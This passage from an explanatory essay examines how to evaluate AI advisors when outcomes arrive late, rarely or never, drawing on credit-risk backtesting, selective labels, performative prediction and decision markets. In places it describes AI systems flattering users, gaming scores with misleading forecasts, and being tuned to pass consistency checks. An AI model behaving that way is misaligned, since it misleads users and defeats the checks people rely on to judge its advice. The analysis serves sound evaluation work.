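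The note on decision advice instead proposes instructions that tell an AI system to ask for missing context, suggest options the user hasn't considered, question whether the decision process suits the stakes, and disagree openly. Its author tried several scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after worrying test results. The author rated the answers "fairly bad" because they analysed the strategic situation in detail but rarely questioned how the decision was being made.

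The standard in that test was the author's own idea of a good answer, and the note describes the work as taking a couple of days and its conclusions as very tentative. The advice looks sensible, but the test provides no evidence on whether people who receive it make better decisions. The note's rule of thumb is to question a user's framing if the user would thank the advisor for it, "either now or in hindsight". Hindsight is a poor guide here, because a user whose plan succeeded may resent a justified warning.

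Another objection is that some users will think the advisor is pushing an agenda, because Forethought wants it to raise benefits to society that they didn't ask about, such as those of the pandemic bill. Forethought answers that the advisor should say when it is raising such benefits and leave the decision to the user. Disclosing this would also help anyone who later checks the advice against the user's stated aim. If the advisor quietly gave the pandemic bill extra weight, the recommendation would partly reflect the advisor's own aims, but the aide's record would list only the senator's.

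## Outcomes that arrive late or almost never

The packaging firm knows within three months whether its customer has paid. A lender may wait thirty years to learn how a mortgage ended, and an engineer who asks an AI advisor how to prevent a flood hopes that the most important outcome, a flood, never happens. Both the lender and the engineer have to rely on a model long before they have enough outcomes to backtest it.

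### One-year tests of a thirty-year loan

A mortgage that a lender makes in 2026 may not end until 2056. By then the lender will have long since replaced the model that approved it, and most of the people who could have corrected that model will have left. Banks deal with this mainly by forecasting defaults over a shorter period. Their models estimate the probability of default (PD) over the next twelve months, and the lender updates the estimate every year as the borrower's circumstances change. The lender counts defaults during those twelve months, called the performance window, and can then compare them with the forecasts. This gives it a complete test every year, on mortgages of every age.

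But the lender sets the price of the mortgage at the start, and for that it needs the chance of default over the whole term:

lifetime PD = 1 − (1 − PD₁) × (1 − PD₂) × … × (1 − PD₃₀)

PD₁ is the chance of default in the first year, PD₂ is the chance in the second year for borrowers who survived the first, and so on. If every yearly PD is 0.5%, a 30-year mortgage has a lifetime PD of 14%. If the yearly PD rises to 1% from the sixth year, the mortgage has a lifetime PD of 24%. Both figures ignore early repayment. The two mortgages look the same for the first five years. The lender can check how its 1996 mortgages performed in later years, but it made those under different rules and for different customers.

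In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve told banks to backtest even models with long horizons, and to add tests over shorter periods while the data accumulated, including "early warning" metrics that start very shortly after a model goes into use. The agencies called such measures "very important complements" to backtesting but "not substitutes" for it. That guidance, SR 11-7, has lapsed. SR 26-2, from the same agencies, mentions neither long horizons nor early warnings, and lets the approach depend on each bank's objectives, methods and data. The old rule against substituting early measures for backtesting is still a good one, because people want to treat evidence such as six months without trouble as final.

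### Vintages and first payments

Lenders group loans by the year they made them. Each group is called a vintage, and analysts compare vintages at the same age, for example 2025 loans after 12 months with 2024 loans after 12 months.

The overall arrears rate can hide a decline in loan quality that comparing loans of the same age would reveal. Suppose that 1% of a lender's loans are in arrears in their first year and 4% in their second. If it makes 1,000 loans a year, 10 of this year's loans and 40 of last year's are in arrears, or 2.5% of the 2,000. A rival made 1,000 equally good loans last year, then 3,000 this year that are twice as risky. It has 40 old loans and 60 new ones in arrears, which is also 2.5% of its 4,000. The rival's overall rate is no higher because more of its loans are in their first year, when arrears are less common. Among first-year loans alone, the rival's arrears rate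 is 2%, compared with 1% at the first lender.

The earliest warning is a missed payment in the first few months. Few borrowers lose a job that soon after signing, so a cluster of early missed payments suggests the lender misjudged incomes or accepted false applications.

### What the early signs showed before 2008

US subprime mortgages, which lenders made to people with poor credit histories and little savings, severely tested these measures. *The Rise in Mortgage Defaults* (Mayer, Pence and Sherlund, 2008) found that an average of 1.5% of the loans from 2000 to 2004 were in default after 12 months. Of the 2007 loans, 2% were in default within six months and 8% after 12 months. Lenders began reporting a surge in very early defaults at the end of 2006.

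The warning worked, but by the time it was unmistakable, lenders had already made most of the bad loans. *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Demyanyk and Van Hemert, 2007) uses a database that contains about 4 million subprime loans from 2005 and 2006 and only 316,000 from 2007.

The 2005 loans are the more worrying case. After 12 months their default rate was only slightly above the earlier average, yet subprime loans for house purchases from 2005 to 2007 went on to have the highest default rates. The first-year rate partly reflected the steep rise in house prices, because borrowers whose homes have gained value can refinance more easily when they can't pay.

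Demyanyk and Van Hemert compared loans made in different years at equal ages, adjusting for house prices, unemployment and the characteristics of borrowers and loans. After the adjustment, loan quality fell every year from 2001 to 2007. The 2001 loans had the best adjusted record, although their raw record was one of the worst because they went to borrowers with low credit scores in a poor market. The decline also appeared when the researchers used only data up to the end of 2005, so an analyst could have found it in time. But the researchers already knew to adjust for house prices, and an analyst in 2005 might not have.

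The overall rate misled people too. In August 2007 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, said that serious delinquencies on fixed-rate subprime loans had been fairly stable. That was true of all such loans taken together, but fixed-rate mortgages had become less popular, so the average loan was getting older, and the older loans hid the unusually poor early performance of those made in 2006.

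Some loans gave almost no early warning. Borrowers with "option" mortgages could pay less than the interest due and add the rest to their debt. Mayer and colleagues report that more than 90% of option mortgages from 2007 had a larger balance after eight months than at the start. A borrower who paid the minimum on time counted as a good customer while the debt grew. The share of option mortgages in serious delinquency rose from 1% in January 2007 to 15% in July 2008.

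Some of the earliest defaults may also never have reached the database, because lenders often had to buy back a loan they had sold if the borrower missed a payment in the first three months.

### Three hundred cases without a failure

Some outcomes rarely happen. A bank that lends to governments or other banks may go years without a single default. The observed default rate is then zero, but nobody believes the risk is zero, and there are almost no defaults to count in the tests described earlier.

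Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, ask instead how high the PD could be without making the clean record implausible. If each of n independent borrowers has the same PD, p, the chance that none of them defaults is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 95% level, the bank keeps every value of p for which that chance is at least 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05, which gives p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

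For n = 300 the upper bound is 0.99%. A handy approximation is 3/n.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The bound is a 95% upper limit on the PD, not a best guess at it. If the true PD were 0.99%, a group of 300 borrowers would have no defaults one time in twenty, and at any lower PD a clean record would be more common. One default among the 300 would raise the bound only to 1.57%.

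Correlation weakens the evidence here as well. With an asset correlation of 0.12, the bound for 300 borrowers rises from 0.99% to 2.78%, about the same as for 106 independent borrowers. More years of data help a lot. Pluto and Tasche calculate that the bound falls to 0.37% if the same 300 borrowers go five years without a default, even allowing for correlation within and between years.

They also show how to use a ranking. Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers in its best grade, 400 in the middle and 300 in the worst, and nobody has defaulted. If the ranking is right, the best grade can't be riskier than the others, so the most cautious assumption is that all three have the same PD. The bank can then use all 800 borrowers for the best grade, which lowers the bound from 2.95% with 100 borrowers to 0.37%. For the worst grade, the bank can use only that grade's 300 borrowers, so the bound stays at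 0.99%.

The choice of 95% is a weak point because the data can't determine which confidence level to use. For 300 borrowers, the bound is 0.23% at the 50% level and 2.28% at the 99.9% level. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) notes that critics find the method too conservative, although practitioners seem to use it widely, and proposes a Bayesian estimate that needs no confidence level. In a simple version, which treats all PDs as equally likely beforehand, the estimate after n clean cases is 1/(n + 2), or 0.33% for 300. This replaces the arbitrary choice of confidence level with an arbitrary choice of prior belief.

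### An advisor whose worst error is a catastrophe

Suppose an AI advisor tells the operators of a dam how much water to release before each storm, and bad advice could flood a town. Even after 300 storms without a flood, the chance of one could still be as high as 1% per storm. With 20 storms a year, a 1% chance would mean an 87% chance of at least one flood in the next ten years. To bring that upper limit down to one in 10,000 per storm, the operators would need about 30,000 storms without a flood, which would take 1,500 years.

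A hundred similar dams could collect that many in 15 years by pooling their records. But a big weather system would hit several dams at once, and all the dams would have to use the same version of the advisor for the full 15 years. Only part of the old version's record would apply to a new version, and for a failure this rare, even a small change between versions could matter more than everything in that record.

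Most of the 300 storms were probably mild, and almost any advice would have been safe in those. If only five were severe, the bound for severe storms is 45%. As with the bank's worst grade, a long record on easy cases can't lower the bound for hard ones. An AI vendor that reports a million conversations without a serious incident has the same problem if only a few hundred of them could have led to one.

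The operators could count near misses, such as advice to hold back too much water that an engineer corrected in time. Near misses are more common than floods and can show that an advisor is dangerous, but estimating the probability of disaster from them requires guessing how often the engineer would fail to notice the error. The operators could also run the advisor on thousands of simulated storms. This is well worth doing, but the resulting bound applies only to the kinds of storm the simulation's designers thought of.

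When banks lacked the data to test a model before using it, the OCC wanted them to disclose this in reports to users and senior management, and to compensate with other controls. For the dam, those controls might be a fixed limit on how much water the operators hold back and an engineer with the authority to overrule the advisor. Most of the safety would have to come from such controls, because no record the advisor could realistically build up would justify removing them.

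### Retired before the outcomes arrive

Delay is worse for AI advisors because, as in the earlier example, a version may last nine months and forecast defaults a year ahead. For a lender that starts with version A in January 2027, the dates look like this:

| Date | Version in use | One-year outcomes known for version A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | A (first day) | None |
| 30 September 2027 | A (last day) | None |
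| 1 January 2028 | B | Loans from A's first day |
| 30 June 2028 | B (last day) | Loans from A's first six months |
| 30 September 2028 | C | All of A's loans |

When the lender decides in September 2027 whether to accept version B, it has no one-year outcomes for either version. If the forecasts covered five years, version A's record would be complete in September 2032, when the eighth version is in service.

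In September 2027, the lender has six months of payments on loans from January to March. With a mortgage model, lenders can use early measures like these until the final outcomes are known. With an AI advisor, early measures are the only evidence about the current version that can arrive in time to be useful, so it matters how far each one can be trusted.

### Surrogate outcomes

A missed payment is a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome nobody can see yet. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such measurements into one prediction of the later outcome. They estimate how the later outcome depends on the early ones in older cases where both are known, then apply that relation to new cases. They estimate a treatment's long-term effect as the difference in average prediction between people who received the treatment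 and people who didn't.

Suppose the lender sends half its applications, at random, to the AI advisor and half to its old model. Among its older loans, 40% of the borrowers who missed a payment in the first six months defaulted within five years, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the new loans, 5% of the advisor's borrowers miss an early payment and 8% of the old model's do. The predicted five-year default rates are:

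Advisor: 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 3% = 4.9%

Old model: 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 3% = 6.0%

The comparison takes six months instead of five years, and it favours the advisor. But it assumes that early payments have the same relation to default as they did among the older loans. That relation changed for subprime mortgages when house prices fell. The comparison also assumes that borrowers with the same early payments are equally likely to default, whichever system chose them. But the advisor might favour people with just enough savings for the first few instalments. If 5% of its punctual borrowers default later, instead of 3%, its true default rate is 6.8%, which is worse than the old model's.

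Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. Employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. This was a fairly favourable case, because the surrogate was the early part of the outcome itself.

In heart medicine, treatments that improved a surrogate measure increased deaths. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the irregular beats. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported on a trial of two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide. The trial compared drug and placebo only in patients who had already had their irregular beats suppressed by a drug, so treatment had succeeded on the surrogate for all of them. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared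 with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

The easiest surrogate to collect for AI advice is the user's opinion on the day they receive it, but it is probably one of the worst, because flattering advice would score well. Before relying on a surrogate, a lender or a career service can at least test it on old cases, by checking whether the six-month figures would have picked the right model in earlier years.

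### Checking forecasts against one another

Some errors can be found before the outcome is known. If an AI advisor gives a borrower a 4% chance of default within one year and a 3% chance within two, at least one figure is wrong. The same is true if it gives "the borrower repays" and "the borrower doesn't repay" a 70% chance each.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used rules like these in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to test models on tasks where nobody yet knew the right answer. They found, for example, that GPT-4's forecasts of sports records sometimes got worse and then better over the years, although a record can only improve.

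*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures the severity of an inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell it two bets for $0.60 each, one on each candidate, that pay $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, gaining at least $0.20. Across a range of AI forecasters, those with fewer such inconsistencies tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved.

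That correlation is encouraging, but it comes from questions with short horizons. The researchers also released a set of questions that resolve by 2028, which should give some evidence about longer ones. A more basic problem is that passing consistency checks is weak evidence that an advisor is accurate, although failing them is a good reason to reject it. An advisor that overstates every borrower's yearly risk of default threefold can pass every check. And once developers know that customers use the measure, they can adjust the answers until they are consistent, without learning anything about the borrowers.

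Human experts also have trouble with long-range forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes a large survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, so the two dates don't strictly contradict each other, but a 69-year gap is hard to explain by slow adoption. Even when the definition stayed the same, changing how a question was framed could move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

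### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to reward forecasters when no outcome is available. Each forecaster is scored on how closely they predict the answers of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If both groups work hard and can't communicate, a forecaster's best guess about the other group's answer should be their own best guess about the truth. On questions whose outcomes became known, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on outcomes.

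The method depends on that separation, because two AI advisors built on the same model would predict each other very well whether or not either was right. If both give a group of cafés a PD of 2% and the true figure is 6%, they still get perfect reciprocal scores.

Reciprocal scoring also can't settle a real disagreement. Karger and other researchers used it in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and the median expert put it at 6%, and months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Each group could learn to predict the other's figure, but that would provide no evidence about which figure is better.

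### From short range to long range

The remaining substitute is to measure accuracy on forecasts of a few months and extrapolate. Suppose an advisor removes 60% of the error of an uninformed forecast at three months, 50% at six months and 40% at twelve. If it loses ten points with every doubling of the horizon, it will still remove 17% at five years. If it instead loses a fifth of its remaining skill every six months, as it did between months six and twelve, it will remove only 7%. The difference matters to a user planning for 2031, but a year of results can't reliably tell these two patterns apart.

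Direct evidence on long-range forecasts is scarce because few people wrote down dated probabilities and kept them. Much of what exists comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that experts' accuracy in his early studies fell towards chance about five years out. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within a year.

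Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) later scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes, where expertise had given no advantage at short range. This is the best available sign that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting, but it is not conclusive, because the study covered only two slow-moving subjects and very few countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period.

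Faster-moving subjects look less promising. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. One surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster, but this one came after only three years, and the superforecasters had outstanding records over shorter periods.

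Sarma and colleagues are sceptical of forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Its arrival is a single event, which they treat as still to come, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. They argue that a forecaster who is well calibrated on short, precise questions may not be on long, vague ones, and they rate predictions of a specific year as a weak signal. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and language models wrote most of the review's first draft, with researchers directing and checking them. But Tetlock's results give no reason to dismiss the argument. In an older analysis that they cite, of 95 predictions about AI, the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures.

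They recommend holding forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. A user could do the same with an AI advisor by asking it what should be visible by 2028 if its forecast for 2040 is right. Suppose the advisor gives a rapid economic transformation by 2040 a 20% chance. It also says that AI systems are 60% likely to pass a certain test by 2028 if that transformation is coming, and 30% likely if it isn't. If they pass, the odds double and the 20% becomes 33%. The user can score the 2028 forecast in the ordinary way, but the two conditional figures are long-range judgements that nobody has tested. If the advisor had given 50% in both cases, the 2028 result would be no evidence about 2040.

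## Outcomes that are never seen or that the advice changes

A user can wait until 2040 to see whether the economic transformation happened, but waiting doesn't help with some forecasts. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and engineers who strengthen a dam after a warning can't find out whether it would have failed without the work. If someone asks an AI advisor whether to give up a job to care for a parent, people may never agree on what a good result would be.

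### The applicants a lender refuses

Suppose a lender approves 70% of its applicants, and 3% of those borrowers default. The default rate among all applicants also depends on the 30% who got no loan:

overall rate = 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × (default rate the refused would have had)

| Default rate the refused would have had | Overall default rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 8.1% |
| 100% | 32.1% |

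Without an assumption about the refused applicants, the lender knows only that the overall rate is between 2.1% and 32.1%. A million more applications wouldn't narrow that range, because 30% of them would still have no outcome.

This is the problem of selective labels, where outcomes appear only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. It does little harm if the lender only wants to check its PDs for people like those it already approves, but it matters a great deal if the lender is thinking of switching to an advisor that would approve different people.

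Suppose the old model approved 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 21 of those borrowers defaulted. An AI advisor would also have approved 700, but it would have replaced 100 of the old model's borrowers, 6 of whom defaulted, with 100 people the old model refused. The other 600 borrowers are the same under both systems. So the advisor is better only if fewer than 6 of the 100 people it added would have defaulted, but the lender has no outcomes for them.

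Doctors have the same problem, which they call verification bias. Estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the test that settles whether they have the disease, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains.

The missing outcomes are also all from refusals. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* points out that nobody can observe a mistaken refusal, and that this may push decision makers to be too harsh. A vendor whose customers look only at defaults among approved loans could improve its record by recommending refusal in every doubtful case.

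### Guessing how the refused would have behaved

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid. One method, extrapolation, uses a model built on accepted applicants to label the refused ones as good or bad, then builds a new model on all applicants. Another, reweighting, counts accepted applicants more heavily to represent refused ones with similar scores. If a score band contains 80 accepted and 20 refused applicants, each accepted applicant counts as 100/80, or 1.25, people.

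Both methods assume that accepted and refused applicants with the same score are equally likely to default. That can fail if a loan officer refused some applicants because of court judgments that aren't in the data. The inference then rests entirely on expert judgement, according to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), and nobody can test whether it is right. The assumption is common in practice. *An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques* (Gregory and Etimova, 2013), a presentation from the credit bureau Experian, lists it as a drawback of a quick method based on a general credit score.

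To test reject inference properly, a researcher needs data from a lender that refused almost nobody. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) uses such data on 12,208 people who applied for a credit product in 1997. About 35% of them ended up in debt recovery within a year. Crook and Banasik also knew which applicants the lender would normally have refused, so they could hide those applicants' outcomes, apply reject inference and check the results.

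Including the applicants the lender would have rejected hardly improved the model. A model built only on those the lender would have accepted had an AUC of 0.782 across all applicants, compared with 0.784 for a model built on everyone. Reweighting lowered the first model's AUC to 0.777. Extrapolation changed almost nothing, and the researchers called it "both useless and harmless".

Testing a model only on accepted applicants did much more damage. When Crook and Banasik treated only the safest fifth of applicants as accepted, the resulting model had an AUC of 0.865 on similar applicants but 0.782 on all applicants. The share it classified correctly fell from 89% to 70%. The fall in AUC is better evidence, because 89% of the safest fifth were good customers, so approving all of them would also have been right 89% of the time. The data came from a single lender with very risky customers, so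 the gap may be smaller at other lenders.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, reached a similar conclusion with data from a lender of small loans that had approved some applicants at random. They found "modest potential" in reject inference and more in better evaluation. Their evaluation method assigns each refused applicant an assumed chance of default, repeatedly draws outcomes from those chances, and averages the model's score across accepted and refused applicants together. Using it to decide how many people to approve raised profit by about 8% in their tests. But the method needs a sensible guess about refused applicants' chances of default, which most lenders don't have.

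Credit bureaus can replace some of the guesses with facts. If one bank refuses a café a loan and another grants it one, the bureau may record whether the café repaid. Crook and Banasik cite an earlier study of business leases, by Ash and Meester, in which using bureau data on refused applicants gave an estimate considerably closer to the true share of bad cases than using accepted applicants alone. But cafés that found a loan elsewhere are probably safer than those that every bank refused. The second bank may also have set different terms from the first, such as a different interest rate or a requirement for security.

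### Approving a few at random

The lender gets much better evidence if it approves a few of the refused applicants, as FICO suggests for overrides, and chooses them by lot. Each approved applicant then counts in inverse proportion to their chance of approval:

estimated default rate = (1/N) × Σ (oᵢ / πᵢ), summed over approved applicants

N is the number of applicants, oᵢ the outcome, as in the Brier score, and πᵢ the borrower's chance of approval.

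Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants. It approves the 7,000 above its cut-off, and 210 of them default. It also approves a random tenth of the 3,000 below the cut-off, and 36 of those 300 default. Each of the 36 had a 10% chance of approval and so counts ten times. The estimated default rate for all applicants is therefore (210 + 360) / 10,000, or 5.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.6% to 6.8%. Without the random approvals, the lender could only place the rate between 2.1%, if none of the 3,000 would have defaulted, and 32.1%, if all of them would have.

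The random loans also help the bank choose between the old model and the AI advisor. Of 10,000 applicants, about 1,000 would be approved only by the advisor, and the lottery would reveal outcomes for about 100 of them. That is enough to tell a 6% default rate from 15%, but not from 8%.

This information is expensive. If the lender earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default, as in an earlier example, the 300 random loans lose about $137,000, while the 7,000 ordinary loans earn $777,000. The lender could save money by giving the riskiest applicants only a 1% chance of approval, but each one approved would then count 100 times, and one extra default would move the estimated default rate by a percentage point.

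Default also harms borrowers, since it can damage their credit record for years. A lender may reasonably decide never to lend to people it expects to default. It then has no repayment data on them, and no weighting of other borrowers' data can supply it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that the usual corrections assume everyone had some chance of selection, an assumption that is rarely reasonable when experts find certain cases easy to reject.

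### Lenient and strict judges

A court may assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses this variation to compare algorithms with human decision makers, in a method called contraction. This avoids having to release defendants at random to see who comes back, which a court can't do.

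Suppose two judges each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 72 miss it. To test an algorithm, a researcher ranks the lenient judge's 900 by predicted risk and treats the riskiest 100 as if they had been jailed. If 35 of those 100 missed court, then 55 of the remaining 800 did. The algorithm would release as many defendants as the strict judge, with 55 missed court dates instead of 72. The researcher doesn't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done, because the lenient judge released all 900.

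Contraction can't test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did, and it needs that judge to have handled many cases. A bank could use contraction if it assigned loan files to officers at random and some officers were stricter than others.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied similar reasoning to about 750,000 defendants in New York City. If an algorithm had chosen additional people to jail from among those the most lenient judges released, it could have matched the stricter judges' reduction in missed court dates while jailing only 48% as many additional people as they did. In a simulation where the algorithm decided every case, it could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

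The last two figures are less certain, because the simulation had to estimate outcomes for people who had been in jail. A judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the file, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information leads to misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial results, for particular measures of error, when the decision maker saw more than the algorithm. An exact estimate requires assuming that the recorded facts account for who was released, and that everybody had some chance of release and of detention.

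### When the forecast changes the event

Even a lender that could see every outcome would have trouble if its forecasts affected those outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the thing it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

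Suppose a firm's true chance of default is 4% at the bank's lowest rate, and each percentage point in the stated PD raises the rate enough to add half a point:

true chance of default = 4% + 0.5 × stated PD

If the bank states a PD of 4%, then 6% of similar firms default. Its analysts take this for drift and refit the model to predict 6%, after which 7% default. Further refits raise the stated PD to 8%, where it stops because 8% of the firms then default. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that repeated refitting converges to a stable point if outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

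The stable model would pass any backtest, even though half of the defaults it predicts happen only because of the interest rates it led the bank to charge.

Performativity also breaks the rule that an honest forecast gets the best expected Brier score. The honest forecast of 8% has an expected score of 0.074. If the model instead forecasts 0%, the bank charges its lowest rate, 4% of the firms default and the expected score improves to 0.040. This false forecast helps the borrowers, but a false forecast can also hurt them. For a firm with a 50% chance of surviving if its bank keeps lending, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.25. If a forecast of 95% failure makes the bank withdraw its credit, and 95% of such firms then fail, the expected score improves to 0.048.

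In a later review with a similar title, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, which is finding the existing pattern, from steering, which is changing it. Either can produce a good score. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape events while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. It then asks whether such predictors are valuable. We can't tell from a track record of forecasts and outcomes, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the forecast had been different.

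### A flood warning that people heed

Some forecasts are made so that people can prevent the predicted outcome, and they turn out wrong when the prevention works. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition so that doctors can prevent it. A warning about a weak dam is similar.

Suppose an AI advisor gives each of 50 dams a 20% chance of failing within ten years. Engineers strengthen all of them, and none fails. The advisor's Brier score is 0.04, which is worse than the 0.0001 of a rival that gave every dam a 1% chance. The advisor also badly fails the calibration test described earlier, with a Z of −3.5, because its forecasts implied 10 failures. The record would be the same whether the advisor prevented ten disasters or the dams were sound all along and the owners wasted their money.

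The advisor should have given two forecasts for each dam, perhaps a 20% chance of failure if nobody strengthens it and 1% if somebody does. Once somebody strengthens a dam, what happens to it can test only the 1% forecast. If the advisor had said 60% instead of 20%, its record would be no worse, and more owners would have listened. Scoring forecasts only against what happened therefore gives a vendor no reason to avoid exaggerated warnings.

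The owners could look at dams where someone ignored the warning, but the owners of those dams may have had good reasons to think their dams were safe. A lottery would give fairer evidence. If crews can strengthen only ten dams a year, the authorities could draw the order at random among dams of similar risk and watch the ones still waiting. But the waiting dams would provide only about 100 years of exposure in total, with roughly two failures expected if the advisor's forecasts are accurate. It would also be hard to tell a town that its dam was near the end of the queue because of a random draw.

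### Forecasts for the option nobody chose

Research on decision markets explains why some randomness is hard to avoid. In a decision market, people forecast what would happen under each of several options, and a decision maker uses those forecasts to choose one. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that because only the chosen option happens, an ordinary scoring rule no longer makes honest forecasting the best strategy.

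Suppose a company will open a shop in either France or Spain and picks whichever has the higher forecast. Its advisor believes the shop has a 40% chance of success in France and 10% in Spain. If the advisor reports both honestly, the company chooses France and the advisor's expected Brier score is 0.24. If it reports 5% for France, the company chooses Spain and the expected score is 0.09. The advisor gets a better (lower) score by sending the company to the worse country, because failure there is easier to predict.

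The remedy is to give each option some chance of selection and divide the score by that chance. Say the company takes the favourite nine times in ten and the other option one time in ten. A score in the favoured country is divided by 0.9 and one in the other by 0.1, so the chances cancel out on average:

expected score = 0.9 × (favourite's score / 0.9) + 0.1 × (other's score / 0.1)

Honest forecasts now have an expected total of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, whichever country is the favourite. Reporting 5% for France raises the total to about 0.45, which is worse. The lender used the same inverse weighting for its random approvals.

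*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues about markets whose prices are used to choose between options. Under the theorem, honest forecasting is strictly the best policy only if every option has a non-zero chance of being chosen. The 2021 paper finds an exception, under technical conditions, when forecasters report at the same time without seeing one another's answers. None of them knows which option the combined forecasts will favour, and this uncertainty serves the same purpose as choosing at random. A company with several truly independent advisors might be able to use this exception, but a company with only one could not.

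Here too, randomising sometimes leads to the worse choice. One time in ten the company opens the shop in Spain, which lowers its average chance of success from 40% to 37%. That loss may be acceptable for a chain that opens fifty shops a year. A company opening its only foreign shop would be foolish to let a lottery decide, and a promise to do so would be hard to believe. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) makes clear that forecasters have to trust that every option could happen.

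*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking instead about something the decision maker can observe whichever option it takes. For the dams, the advisor could forecast how much erosion the engineers will find when they open up each one. The engineers can check this forecast before they strengthen anything, so they would see if the advisor had invented a danger. This looks like the best way to check warnings, although erosion is only a proxy for failure and may not predict it well.

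### Questions without an agreed outcome

Some advice has no outcome that would settle whether it was right. Two sisters ask an AI advisor whether their father should move into a care home. A year later he is safer, lonelier and further from his friends. The sisters agree on this but disagree about whether the move was a mistake, because one cares most about his safety and the other about his independence. As with the bypass operation, a track record can test the advisor's forecast of fewer falls but not its view that fewer falls justified the move.

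A unique choice is hard to evaluate for a different reason. People in a country deciding whether to leave a currency union may all agree that they want higher incomes. But the country will choose only once, in circumstances no other country has shared, so it can't observe what would have happened had it chosen differently, and it has no similar cases to compare with.

The user's approval is also a poor substitute for the outcome. A study in *Science*, covered in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), found that chatbots tend to flatter people who ask for personal advice, even when those people describe harmful or illegal behaviour.

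People do pay some attention to reasons. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it was poorly justified. That is mildly reassuring, but a persuasive argument could still lead people to adopt bad advice. For questions like these, users can check the facts an advisor relies on and whether it has understood what they care about.

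### Trials of AI advice

A randomised trial is the best available method when outcomes are hidden or the advice changes events. Researchers randomly choose who gets the advice, then compare the average results of those who get it and those who do not.

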